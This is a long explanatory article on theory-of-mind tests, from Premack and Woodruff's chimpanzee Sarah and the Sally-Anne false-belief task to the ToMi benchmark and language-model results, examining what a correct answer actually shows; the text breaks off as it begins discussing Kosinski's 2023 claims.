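# Theory of mind tests for AI: what is true and what an observer will believe

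## The false-belief test and what passing it was taken to show

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and aims to others and to use these to predict what they will do. People use it constantly, mostly without noticing. Anyone who sees a neighbour pat one coat pocket after another concludes that the neighbour wants the keys and doesn't know where they are. Psychologists began testing for this ability in the late 1970s, first in a chimpanzee and soon afterwards in young children. Since 1983 they have relied mainly on the false-belief task, a short story in which a character misses a change and so holds a belief that is no longer true. The person taking the test has to say what the character will think or do. This simple design grew out of a dispute over a much more elaborate one.

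### Sarah and the man in the cage

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wanted to know whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states to anyone. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour.

Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old who had lived in the laboratory since before her first birthday. She had taken cognitive tests five days a week for ten years and had watched a lot of commercial television. They showed her four thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach some bananas. The bananas hung overhead, lay outside the bars, or lay behind a box that blocked his reach. In the hardest version, heavy cement blocks weighed the box down. The trainer paused each tape at its last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs and left the room to avoid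 giving hints. One photograph showed the solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah put her choice beside the television and rang a bell. She chose correctly 21 times out of 24, and all three errors were on the tape with the cement blocks.

Sarah's correct choices had several possible explanations. Premack and Woodruff could rule out that she was matching objects in the photograph to objects on the screen, since every scene contained the same objects. They favoured the explanation that Sarah thought the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. But she might instead have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it, or put herself in the man's place and picked what she would do.

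More tapes helped somewhat. Sarah chose a key for a man locked in a cage and a burning roll of paper for a man shivering beside a dead heater. When she had to choose between the same object in different states (a key intact, twisted or broken), she made one mistake in twelve, which the researchers attributed to photographs they had shrunk to save money. They also filmed the banana problems with two different actors: Keith, her favourite trainer, and a man they call Bill, for whom she showed no affection. This time some of the photographs showed mishaps. Sarah chose the good outcome for Keith eight times out of eight, but for Bill only twice in eight. Her other choices for Bill included pictures of him falling over the box or lying on the floor with cement blocks strewn over him. Because her answers depended on who was in the cage, it is hard to argue that she was simply imagining herself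 there. It is equally hard to read her choices as predictions, since she may have been picking what she would like to see.

None of these experiments tested whether Sarah understood belief. In the one that came close, a four-year-old girl and a woman faced the same six tasks, and the researchers hoped Sarah would expect the child to do worse. She picked the correct outcome in five of six trials for each actress, and the researchers then recalled that children of four and a half can do all six tasks anyway. They regarded Sarah's own knowledge of the world as only a preliminary, and knew they still had to test what she knew about what someone else knows. For that they had sketched, but not yet run, an experiment with a film within a film. Sarah would watch an observer watching a prisoner fumble with keys as a lion crept up, and would indicate which ending the observer would choose.

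### Why the belief has to be false

Several philosophers, including Dennett (1978) in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, replied to the chimpanzee paper in the same journal and suggested a simpler test. Bloom and German (2000) illustrate the reasoning in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose A knows that there is chocolate in the basket and sees B looking for food. A may well expect B to go to the basket, but A can make this correct prediction just by knowing where the chocolate is, without thinking about B's mind.

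Sarah's successes have the same weakness. The men in the films were never mistaken about their situation, so an animal that understood cages, heaters and bananas could pick every right photograph without considering the men's beliefs. When a person's belief is true, predicting from the belief gives the same answer as predicting from the facts, and no number of correct predictions can show which method the subject used. When the belief is false, the answers differ, and only the prediction based on the belief will be right.

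Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, proposed nearly the same design as practical advice to the experimenters. He suggested varying what the actor had seen of the situation. For example, Sarah could watch someone turn the key while the man is looking away, or sneak the box off behind a screen. He also explained why such a test would still fall short of proof. A subject can in principle always predict the actor's behaviour from the evidence using rules about behaviour alone. The case for crediting her with beliefs about beliefs is that these rules become dauntingly complicated while the mental explanation stays simple. But for a single false-belief story, the simple rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough. This difficulty has persisted in work on animals, where it is called the logical problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia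 of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, last revised November 2025).

NeuroDiving's podcast episode *An Intellectualist Fossil*, based on an interview with Dennett, traces his idea to a puppet show he watched in 1964. He also concluded that researchers should look for spontaneous behaviour such as laughter, because verbal questions would make the results impossible to interpret. Psychologists adopted the false-belief scenario but still used verbal questions.

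### Maxi, then Sally

In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the argument into an experiment for children between three and nine. Each child heard two stories like this one. Maxi's mother puts his chocolate in a cupboard, then moves it to another cupboard while he is away. When Maxi comes back for his chocolate, the child is asked where he will look. The child knows the chocolate has moved but has to assume that Maxi still believes it is in the old place, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. None of the three-year-olds pointed to the old place in both stories, compared with 57 per cent of those between four and six and 86 per cent of those between six and nine.

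In the next part of the stories, Maxi wants either to mislead a rival about where the chocolate is or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had understood his mistake worked out 85 per cent of the time that he would send the friend to the old cupboard and the rival to the new one, where the chocolate actually is.

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, simplified the story so that children with limited language could follow it. The experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child can tell them apart. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. Anne takes the marble and hides it in her box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble (the belief question), where the marble really is (the reality question) and where it was in the beginning (the memory question). The experimenter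 then repeats the scene but puts the marble in a pocket, which gives the child three places to point at.

Twenty autistic children took part, with an average age just under twelve, along with fourteen children with Down's syndrome and twenty-seven typically developing children of about four and a half. The Down's syndrome group was included to test whether a general intellectual disability would account for failure. The researchers also biased the comparison against their own hypothesis by using autistic children with a higher mental age than either of the other groups. Every child answered the reality and memory questions correctly. On the belief question, 23 of the 27 typically developing children and 12 of the 14 with Down's syndrome were right both times. Of the autistic children, 4 were right both times and 16 were wrong both times. Those sixteen were not pointing at random, because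 in the second scene they all pointed to the experimenter's pocket, where the marble was, and never to the box that had held it a few minutes before.

The two extra questions serve different purposes. The reality question identifies children who pass without having thought about Sally at all. A child who wasn't paying attention when Anne moved the marble might think it is still in the basket, and so say that Sally will look there. The memory question identifies children who understand that Sally will go back to where she left the marble, but point to the box because they have forgotten where that was. A wrong answer about Sally begins to suggest a difficulty with her belief only when the child has answered both extra questions correctly.

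This story illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. Sally is the observer, meaning the person whose belief the test-taker has to predict. The reality and memory questions are about how things are or were, regardless of who knows it, and the belief question is about what someone thinks or will do because of it. Maarten Sap and colleagues later labelled these two kinds of question FACT and MIND. Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief, and Anne's belief about what Sally believes is a second-order belief. The two can differ. If Sally peeps through the keyhole during the move without Anne noticing, Sally knows that the marble is in the box, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket.

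A reality default is answering a question about belief with the true state of affairs, as the sixteen children did. A true-belief control is the same story, except that Sally stays in the room and watches the move, so her belief matches reality. The 1985 experiment had no such control, and comparing the answers side by side shows why one is needed.

| | Sally is out of the room | Sally watches the move |
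|---|---|---|
| Where is the marble really? | box | box |
| Where was it in the beginning? | basket | basket |
| Where will Sally look? | basket | box |
| Answer of someone who always names the real place | box (wrong) | box (right) |
| Answer of someone who always names the first place | basket (right) | basket (wrong) |

In the false-belief version, the right answer about Sally is also the right answer about where the object was first. A test-taker can therefore pass, including the reality and memory questions, by naming the current location when the question contains the word "really" and the first location otherwise. Neither version is much use alone, because it takes the true-belief version to expose this trick and the false-belief version to expose a test-taker who defaults to the current location when asked about Sally.

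### What a pass was taken to show

The result in children has held up across many studies. By 2001, Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson had pooled 178 studies with 591 separate conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Children usually go from failing to passing between the ages of three and five. Many psychologists took this to mean that children stop assuming people act according to how the world actually is, and come to understand that people act on beliefs that may be wrong. Alison Gopnik, whom Bloom and German quote, described a shift at about four to "a representational model of the mind". On this view, a child who passes has acquired the concept of belief, which some psychologists considered the last component of an adult theory of mind.

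Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that the autistic children who failed had a specific difficulty in attributing beliefs, because they had kept track of the marble, remembered where it started, and had a higher mental age than children who passed. Four of the twenty autistic children did pass, so the claim that "autistic children lack a theory of mind" was already too strong. Neurodiversity advocates have since objected to describing autism in terms of deficits at all.

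Passing a false-belief test does not seem to mark the end of theory-of-mind development, even in typically developing children. In a 2009 review of the evidence, Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill found that children who pass still have trouble with how people come by their beliefs, how beliefs combine with desires, and what feelings a false belief will lead to. For example, a child who can say where Sally will look may still struggle to say how she will feel on the way there.

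### More than theory of mind, and less

Bloom and German objected from both sides to equating the false-belief test with theory of mind. They argued that a child can have the concept of belief and still fail, because the task also requires following two characters, noticing that Sally couldn't have seen the move, holding two locations in mind, and understanding that the experimenter is asking where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Beliefs are normally true, so the child must also override a rule of thumb that nearly always works. When experimenters make the question clearer or the real location less conspicuous, many three-year-olds pass. But these changes let children pass only six months to a year earlier, and defenders of the conceptual shift can reply that it comes a little earlier than they had thought.

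Tasks that don't involve belief are stronger evidence against the idea that three-year-olds fail because they lack the concept of belief. In the "screens task", which Daniel Roth and Alan Leslie devised, the child sees a marble go into a box, and then a screen hides the box and the basket next to it. In front of the screen, the experimenter sets up a copy of both, puts a marble in the copied box and moves it to the copied basket. The experimenter then asks where the marble behind the screen is. It is still in the box, but three-year-olds get this wrong, as they do with the Sally task and with questions about an out-of-date photograph. All three tasks require the child to set aside a vivid current state of affairs and answer from another one. Three-year-olds may therefore default to reality because of this general difficulty, and the false-belief task alone can't distinguish that from a missing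 concept. Older autistic children, by contrast, pass the screen and photograph tasks but fail the Sally task, which supports the original conclusion about them much better than the 1985 data could.

The other half of the argument is that much of theory of mind doesn't involve false beliefs. Bloom and German cite an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf, with a parent either present or out of the room. When the children later asked the parent for help, they named the toy and gestured towards the shelf more often if the parent had missed the event. They were adjusting to what the parent knew, two years before children typically pass the standard test. Typical three-year-olds and many older autistic children also get the same score on the Sally-Anne test, even though they differ greatly in conversation, pretence and dealing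 with other people.

Bloom and German still saw a use for the task, because they thought passing it was informative even if failing it may mean little. Other researchers suspect that children can pass without any idea of belief. *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, a monograph from Arizona State University with data on 580 children aged four to seven, presents the case that they use a shortcut called perceptual access reasoning. The child reasons that Sally didn't see the marble move, so she doesn't know where it is, so she will get it wrong. When the only choices are a basket and a box, the wrong place is the basket, which is also the correct answer to the test. With a third container, there are two wrong places, and the shortcut no longer singles out the basket. Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs*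 (2021) reports the researchers' conclusion from such tests that children don't reliably understand false beliefs until six or seven. The shortcut also explains their finding that children old enough to pass the false-belief version fail several kinds of true-belief task. If Sally watches the move, steps out and comes back, a child using the shortcut may decide that she can't see the marble now, so she doesn't know where it is and will go to the wrong place.

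This is a good reason to insist on three locations and on true-belief controls. The claim that children acquire the concept of belief at six or seven is less secure. The second scene of the 1985 experiment had three places to point at, and most of the typical four-year-olds still chose the basket, though one can answer that the box played no part in that version of the story, so no child was tempted to choose it. The true-belief failures also have a rival explanation. When Sally has seen everything, "where will she look?" is such a silly question that an older child may suspect a trick.

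### Infants who look in the right place

Bloom and German wrote that it would be big news if a two-year-old could succeed at a false-belief task. Five years later, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that fifteen-month-olds had succeeded at a version that needed no language. They measured how long infants looked at an event, assuming that infants look longer at what they don't expect. In experiments of this type, an agent hides an object, doesn't see it being moved to a second place, and then reaches for it. The infants behave as if surprised when she reaches toward its actual location.

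Other experimenters measured where children look *before* the agent moves. Victoria Southgate and colleagues used a film in which a bear hides a toy in one of two boxes while a woman watches. A phone rings behind her, and while she is turned away, the bear moves the toy to the other box and then carries it off. Most of the two-year-olds looked towards the box where she would wrongly expect the toy to be. Because the toy was gone, its real location could not draw their eyes to either box.

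Researchers disagree about whether infants at fifteen months already have the understanding of false belief that three-year-olds seem to lack. Baillargeon and others argue that they do, and that three-year-olds fail the spoken test because of its demands on language, memory and self-control. On this view, children have one theory of mind from infancy on. Apperly and Butterfill propose two systems, an early and efficient one that tracks something simpler than belief, and a later one that handles belief itself. Cecilia Heyes thinks that ordinary attention and statistical learning may produce the infants' looking patterns without any mind-reading.

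All of them depend on the findings being solid, and it isn't clear that they are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls infant false belief contentious and cites many contradictory results. The largest study, by 123 authors including Baillargeon herself, had 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. It used films to test whether they distinguish an agent who knows where something is from one who doesn't, which ought to be easier than recognizing a false belief. Adults' eye movements anticipated the agent's action according to what the agent knew, but toddlers' did not, even though the toddlers did anticipate actions from the agent's goal. So the method evidently works, at least for goals and, in adults, for knowledge. The result doesn't refute the earlier experiments, which used other films and measures, but it is hard to be confident that toddlers' eyes follow a false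 belief when they failed to follow ignorance in by far the biggest sample. O'Neill's two-year-olds complicate this further, because they did adjust to ignorance when they wanted a toy.

### A language with no word for "thinks"

A child might be able to handle knowledge and ignorance before false belief, and this order bears on which concept is more basic. Jonathan Phillips and colleagues argued in 2021 that knowledge is the simpler idea and that belief is a later, more advanced one. Philosophers have often treated belief as the basic notion, defining knowledge as belief that is true and justified. To treat Sally as knowing where the marble is, a child only has to connect her to the child's own picture of the room. To treat her as ignorant, the child leaves out that connection. To treat her as having a false belief, the child must build a second picture, with the marble in the basket, and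 keep it separate from the first. The evidence from chimpanzees fits this order. Thirty years after the work with Sarah, controlled experiments had given good evidence that chimpanzees understand what others see and know, but none that they understand false belief.

Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, specify the difference precisely. They treat a theory of mind as a small programming language. Thinking about a social situation means writing a program in that language, so a person cannot think anything its grammar cannot express. They model an adult with a working language called memo, which has statements for what an agent *knows*, *wants*, *chooses* and *thinks*. They model a three-year-old with memo-junior, which is the same language without *thinks* or the related statement *observes*.

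Applied to Sally (the paper's own worked example is a candy box with a pencil inside), the adult's program has two variables for the marble's location. One holds the actual location, the box. The other is inside Sally's *thinks* statement and holds the basket. Sally searches according to the second variable, so she goes to the basket. Memo-junior has no way to write that second variable. The closest program that runs is `Sally: knows(marble.location)`, where *knows* is a pointer to the child's own variable, whose value is "box". The child therefore gives the reality default. No program in memo-junior could have produced the other answer, so the child hasn't forgotten anything or slipped. *Thinks* is also the only statement that can contain other statements, so memo-junior can't represent second-order belief either.

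After the cut, memo-junior can still represent a good deal. In a classic experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, small children who preferred crackers gave broccoli to an adult who had shown a liking for it. Since *wants* requires no second picture of the present, memo-junior can express this. It also gets true-belief controls right. So it is a theory of mind with one specific gap, which is more or less how Bloom and German had described three-year-olds.

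Chandra and colleagues assume that three-year-olds lack *thinks* only for the sake of the example, and whether real three-year-olds lack it is a separate question. Their language, memo, is equally compatible with the opposing view. *Knows* is shorter to write than *thinks*, runs faster and takes less memory, and programmers use it about twice as often in memo's own documentation (87 times against 43). A child with the full language could still use *knows* under pressure, and would then point to the box on the Sally-Anne test just as a child without *thinks* would. Help with memory or a clearer question can help the first child pass but should make no difference to the second, so the three-year-olds who pass simplified versions are evidence that at least some of them have more than memo-junior.

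Language models now solve false-belief stories like the Sally-Anne test, and it is again uncertain what produces the correct answers. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, point out that such stories are common in the models' training text, which was not a concern with four-year-olds, and that small changes to the plot can sharply reduce accuracy.

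## ToMi: separate questions about the object and about a person's belief

A child can take the Sally-Anne test with one story, but the question-answering programs of the 2010s had to train on thousands, so researchers wrote software to generate stories by rule. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) used stories of this kind to ask all three of the 1985 questions (belief, reality and memory) and added a second-order belief question. It took its format from bAbI, a set of toy reading exercises from Facebook. In a typical exercise, Mary goes to the bathroom and then to the office, and the program has to say where she is. By 2018 the best programs failed only one or two of the twenty exercises, but none of the twenty required reasoning about beliefs.

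### Stories written by rule

The generated stories come in three types. In the first two, the false-belief story and its true-belief control, Anne moves milk from the fridge to the pantry. In the third, which continues the false-belief story, Anne also leaves and Sally comes back. All containers are transparent, so Sally sees that the milk is in the pantry. Anne doesn't know that Sally has seen it, so she has a false second-order belief that Sally still thinks the milk is in the fridge. The three story types and four questions make twelve combinations, and the right answer is always the object's first location or its second.

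Nematzadeh and colleagues trained four kinds of neural network on 10,000 examples. When each story stood alone, the best version of every network scored 100 per cent. When several stories came before the question, the scores dropped to between 82 and 94 per cent, short of the 95 per cent required to pass. Adding occasional irrelevant sentences at test time lowered the scores further, to between 77 and 89 per cent.

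A network doesn't seem to understand Sally if an irrelevant sentence can spoil its perfect score. One of the networks also did worse on first-order questions than on second-order ones, the reverse of how people do. The researchers suspected that this had to do with the answer key. In both types of story where someone leaves, the second-order question has the same answer, whereas the first-order question has a different answer in each. To test this, they falsified the key so that the first-order answers matched as well, and the network's median accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. The network learned wrong answers about where Sally would look more easily than right ones because the wrong ones followed a simpler pattern.

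A program could exploit easier patterns. The three sample stories in the paper are four, five and seven sentences long. If the rest are built the same way, a program can identify the story type by counting sentences and then look up the answer among the twelve combinations.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) introduced ToMi, a harder version with randomly inserted distractors. For example, somebody walks into a different room, or the story mentions that Evelyn likes the pumpkin. These distractors make it harder to guess the answer from the length and order of the sentences. The ToMi program tracks what every character believes as it generates a story, and uses this to identify the story's type. It then discards surplus stories so that there are equal numbers of all three types.

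Some of ToMi's second-order questions were labeled with the wrong answer. Its stories also left out the containers' locations, so a reader had to guess whether, for example, a suitcase was in the same room as everything else. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) reports that people's guesses depended on the noun used for the container and sometimes contradicted the official answers. The remedy was to correct the labels and add a sentence giving each container's location. *Think Twice* (2023) also tests models on a similarly corrected version.

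### One story, six kinds of question

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, used ToMi to test GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. They generated 5,994 new test items, read through them, and removed false-belief questions whose official answer was the one an all-knowing narrator would give. They then sampled 1,861 of the remaining questions. Of these, 519 are FACT questions, about where the object is or was, and 1,342 are MIND questions, about where someone thinks it is. The story states all the facts, so anyone who has read it can answer a FACT question without considering what the characters know.

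One of their stories shows how the types differ. Noah and Nathan are in the garden, and there is a banana in a basket. In the false-belief version, Nathan leaves, and then Noah moves the banana to a suitcase. In a true-belief version, Nathan leaves just after the move.

| Type | Question | Nathan leaves | Right answer | Questions of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACT-REAL | Where is the banana really? | before or after | suitcase | 241 |
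| FACT-MEM | Where was the banana at the beginning? | before or after | basket | 278 |
| MIND, first-order, true belief | Where will Nathan look for the banana? | after the move | suitcase | 389 |
| MIND, first-order, false belief | Where will Nathan look for the banana? | before the move | basket | 231 |
| MIND, second-order, true belief | Where does Nathan think that Noah searches for the banana? | after the move | suitcase | 389 |
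| MIND, second-order, false belief | Where does Nathan think that Noah searches for the banana? | before the move | basket | 333 |

The answer in the last row depends on what Nathan thinks Noah believes. Noah put the banana in the suitcase himself and would look for it there. But Nathan missed the move, so he thinks the banana is still in the basket and that Noah thinks so too.

GPT-3 had no special training for these questions. Sap and colleagues showed it between 2 and 24 solved examples of the same question type before each new question. For the MIND questions, half the examples were true-belief and half were false-belief. The researchers then checked which of the two locations the model rated as the more likely continuation, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

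The largest of the three GPT-3 models tested, Davinci, got 90 to 100 per cent of the FACT questions right and 55 to 60 per cent of the MIND questions. The two smaller models never got above 55 per cent on MIND. The middle one got nearly all the FACT questions right, but the smallest had trouble with those too, so we can infer little about its understanding of minds from its failures on MIND.

More examples hardly helped Davinci after the first four, but they did change the kind of mistake it made. Its accuracy on true-belief questions rose up to four examples and then fell, because the model first named the object's last location more often and then less often. In one story, James leaves the playroom, Jackson moves some beans from a treasure chest to the pantry, and James turns up in the living room. Davinci predicted that James would look in the pantry. The last location is the right answer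 whenever the belief is true, so naming it more often looked like progress on half of the test. With more than eight examples, the model did about equally badly on true and false beliefs.

In March 2023 Sap and colleagues added results for newer models, which they tested without solved examples on a random sample of 400 questions. These models had further training to follow instructions, and most had also learned from human ratings of their answers. On the MIND questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 60 per cent and GPT-4 scored 59. The improvement over GPT-3 was almost entirely in the FACT questions. GPT-4 scored 79 per cent on a separate test of everyday social judgement, within ten points of people, so its trouble with ToMi did not reflect a general weakness in social reasoning. The researchers also warned that the newer models had quite possibly seen test questions during training, which if anything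 makes GPT-4's low MIND score more surprising.

### Two systems that know nothing about minds

We can use the counts in the table to check whether 60 per cent should be read as "right somewhat more often than not". Consider two hypothetical systems, one that always names the object's final location, whatever the question, and one that always names its first location.

The first system correctly answers all 241 FACT-REAL questions and all 778 true-belief questions, which is 1,019 out of 1,861, or 55 per cent. The second correctly answers the 278 FACT-MEM questions and the 564 false-belief questions, which is 842, or 45 per cent. Neither system understands anything about the objects or people in the stories. If the first system learns to read just well enough to answer the FACT questions, but still names the final location whenever the question is about a person, its overall score rises to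 70 per cent even though it ignores what people believe.

| System | All questions | FACT | MIND | MIND, true belief | MIND, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the final location | 55% | 46% | 58% | 100% | 0% |
| Always the first location | 45% | 54% | 42% | 0% | 100% |
| Answers FACT correctly, otherwise the final location | 70% | 100% | 58% | 100% | 0% |

The third row matches the headline result for GPT-3, which scored 90 to 100 per cent on FACT and 55 to 60 on MIND. GPT-4's 59 per cent on MIND is one point above what the same rule would score on the full set. Separating FACT from MIND therefore exposes a weakness that an overall 70 per cent would hide, but it can't distinguish a system with a weak grasp of beliefs from one that ignores them. The last two columns help to distinguish them, because a pure reality default would produce 100 and 0 there. Davinci with many examples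 was much closer to even, so it was not simply following that rule.

With 2 to 16 examples, Davinci did better on first-order than on second-order questions, and Sap and colleagues remarked that people also struggle more as beliefs are nested more deeply. But true-belief questions make up 389 of the 620 first-order questions and only 389 of the 722 second-order ones. A system that always named the final location would therefore score 63 per cent on first-order and 54 per cent on second-order questions, and would appear worse at nested beliefs. Over part of this range, Davinci increasingly named the final location, so the mix of questions may explain some of the difference in its scores.

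A stricter scoring rule gives credit only when a system answers every question about a story correctly. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) reports both this score and the ordinary average for GPT-3.5 on thirty corrected ToMi stories. Both single-answer systems score zero under the strict rule, because the "really" and "at the beginning" questions have different answers in the same story. GPT-3.5 again did much better on the reading-comprehension questions than on the first-order questions, and better on the first-order questions than on the second-order ones.

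### Necessary, but not sufficient

Sap and colleagues called the abilities they tested necessary but not sufficient for theory of mind. A system with theory of mind should be able to solve ToMi, but so might a system that has only found a pattern in how the program writes its stories. They acknowledged that a model given enough examples might even reverse-engineer the program. But such shortcuts can only raise a score, so they weaken a claim that models have theory of mind more than a finding that GPT-3 does badly.

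That is a fair defence against shortcuts, but the "necessary" half has other weaknesses. A reader with a good theory of mind will miss questions whose official answers are wrong, or will place the suitcase in another room. Sap and colleagues had removed the wrong answers they noticed, and they took the nearly perfect FACT scores as a sign that odd details, such as bananas in closets, weren't confusing the model. FACT scores can't rule out the problem with the rooms, because where the banana is doesn't depend on who could see it. As Bloom and German argued about three-year-olds, a failure may also come from some other demand of the task.

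Sap and colleagues attributed GPT-3's failure at something most five-year-olds can do to the kind of text it was trained on. Most of it was what they call static text, self-contained documents written for a general audience, such as news articles and encyclopedia entries. They listed several things this text leaves out. Writers skip what their readers already know, so the obvious steps of social reasoning seldom appear in print. The text shows the words a writer chose, but not the reasons or the alternatives. If someone asks where Taylor lives and gets the answer "Somewhere in the U.S.", the vagueness suggests that the speaker doesn't know or won't tell, but to infer this, one has to consider what else the speaker could have said. Static text also doesn't record whether the reader understood, whereas a child who says something confusing gets a puzzled look.

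Their last point was that texts tend to follow one main character and say much less about what the others think. The other half of their study, which used a multiple-choice test about everyday situations called SocialIQa, gave some evidence for this. GPT-3 got at most 55 per cent, more than 30 points below people, and consistently did better on questions about the main character. In one item, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children for the summer. The question asks what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 chose saving up for a vacation, which is presumably what Aubrey wanted to do. The right answer was to let Aubrey know that they are appreciated. Even GPT-4 scored 7 points lower when the question was about someone other than the main character.

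This account explains the ToMi results less convincingly. Noah and Nathan are equally prominent in the story, and nothing in it depends on why anyone chose a particular word. Only the first omission fits well. Hardly anyone writes "Nathan left the garden, so he did not know that the banana had moved", because every reader can work that out. Sap and colleagues proposed training on dialogue, on stories that spell out what people are thinking, or through interaction, and doubted that scale alone would be enough. We can't tell from later models whether it would have been, because developers made the models bigger and changed the training at the same time.

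### People find the mental questions harder too

The argument from GPT-3's scores relies on the assumption that FACT and MIND questions are otherwise about equally difficult, so that the gap must come from something missing. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) compared factual and mental-state questions in both adults and language models. They wrote seven new stories of about 200 words, on subjects such as marital infidelity and rivalry at work. Each story has ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about facts. The mental statements involve two to six nested states, such as what one person believes another wants a third to think. Each has a factual counterpart with the same number of basic propositions, to match its grammatical complexity. Half the statements are true, so always answering "true"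 scores no better than chance.

The researchers collected 29,259 answers from people in the UK whose first language was English. Each participant read one story and judged one statement. Humans scored 97.5 per cent on the factual statements and 90.4 per cent on the mental ones, a gap that does not show they lack a theory of mind. GPT-4 scored 94.3 and 88.6 per cent, a smaller gap than the human one. Flan-PaLM, a Google model, scored 93.6 and 84.3 per cent.

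Street and colleagues marked the majority's answer to each statement, to get one answer per statement as with the models, so these human figures are not the accuracy of a typical person. Most people gave the wrong answer on nearly one in ten of the mental statements, and the score doesn't show how many people were wrong on the others. Letting some participants keep the story on the screen made no significant difference, so forgetting doesn't explain the gap between factual and mental statements. The most likely reason is that a factual statement requires only recall, while a mental statement also requires an inference.

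The weaker models in the same experiment had almost no gap between their scores on statements about facts and statements about minds, but they could not do the task. LaMDA, an early Google model, answered "true" to every statement and scored exactly 50 per cent on both kinds. PaLM scored 59.6 per cent on facts and 59.3 per cent on minds.

A gap between FACT and MIND scores is therefore poor evidence by itself, in either direction. The case against GPT-3 rests on its MIND scores rather than the gap. Those scores were so close to guessing that a rule which ignores belief would do as well, even though the model had plainly followed the story. GPT-4's results are harder to interpret, because it scored 59 per cent on bananas and suitcases but 89 per cent on nested intentions in family dramas, with a 50 per cent chance of guessing right in both. Street and colleagues discuss the general problem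 as one of performance and competence, since a system can have an ability and fail a test of it, or pass the test by other means. They regard their results as evidence that GPT-4 has some ability beyond surface statistics, partly because they wrote the stories themselves and no model could have trained on them. They also accept that true-or-false judgements about characters may not carry over to conversation.

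### Newer models and better prompts

ToMi scores have risen a good deal since 2023. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, tested several models on 1,000 ToMi questions, first with a plain prompt and then with one they designed. In their own prompt, they ask the model which events the character does and does not know about, and tell it to think step by step before answering.

| Model | False-belief questions, plain prompt | False-belief questions, PICTURE prompt | All questions, plain prompt | All questions, PICTURE prompt |
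|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.6% | 83.5% | 68.5% | 77.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 56.7% | 86.3% | 63.8% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3% | 85.3% | 67.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 80.2% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o came out in 2024 and the Gemma and Qwen models are small, so the table understates what the strongest models of 2026 can do. It is mainly useful for showing how much the prompt matters. Changing the prompt raised Gemma's false-belief score by almost thirty points with no further training.

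Jeon and Lee got the idea for the prompt from a preliminary experiment in which they edited the stories. Before every event that a character had missed, they inserted a phrase stating that the character did not know about it. Accuracy on false-belief questions rose substantially, and accuracy on true-belief questions did not fall. The inserted phrases state the kind of obvious step that writers leave out, so the result fits the one part of Sap and colleagues' account that seemed to apply to ToMi. It also suggests that many of the errors occur in working out who knows what, since the models mostly use that information when the story states it.

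Wording can also affect accuracy in less sensible ways. When Jeon and Lee replaced their question with an instruction to completely ignore what the character thinks, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 76.7 per cent of the false-belief questions correctly, twelve points more than with the plain prompt. With a remark about the beautiful weather in the same position, it got 57.8 per cent. Apparently, merely mentioning that the character thinks something helped.

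OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better on false-belief questions than on true-belief ones, the reverse of a reality default. On a reworded version of ToMi, o1 got at least 96 per cent of the false-belief questions right at every level of effort, but never reached 50 per cent on the true-belief questions. The smaller o3-mini, at its highest effort, got 99.5 per cent on false belief and 28.5 per cent on true belief. The false-belief scores alone would not have revealed this weakness. The pattern resembles that of the older children who pass the false-belief test but go wrong when Sally has seen everything.

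In a related task with coloured containers, described in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models had to say how likely a character was to look in each container. GPT-5 put about 100 per cent on the container where she believed the object to be and nothing on the one where it really was, whether it reasoned a little or a lot. GPT-4o-mini put only 12 to 35 per cent on the container where she believed the object to be and spread the rest around, as if it had been asked where the object might be.

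The "not sufficient" half of Sap and colleagues' claim matters when models score high. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) compares two ways of training models for tests of this type: reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, and ordinary fine-tuning, which here did not train the model to write out structured reasoning. The fine-tuned models often did as well or better, and their skill carried over to other theory-of-mind tests. The paper's explanation is that the models, especially small ones, may learn rules that work for the way these tests are built, without simulating anyone's mental state.

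## Kosinski's tests and Ullman's altered versions

Sap and colleagues concluded in 2022 that GPT-3 had little grasp of what people believe. A few months later, Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about its successors. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that GPT-3.5 solved 90 per cent of a new set of false-belief tasks and GPT-4 solved 95 per cent. Kosinski suspected that this ability had emerged without anyone building it in. Written language is full of characters who want things and get things wrong, so a program learning to predict text would do better if it could keep track of what they believe.

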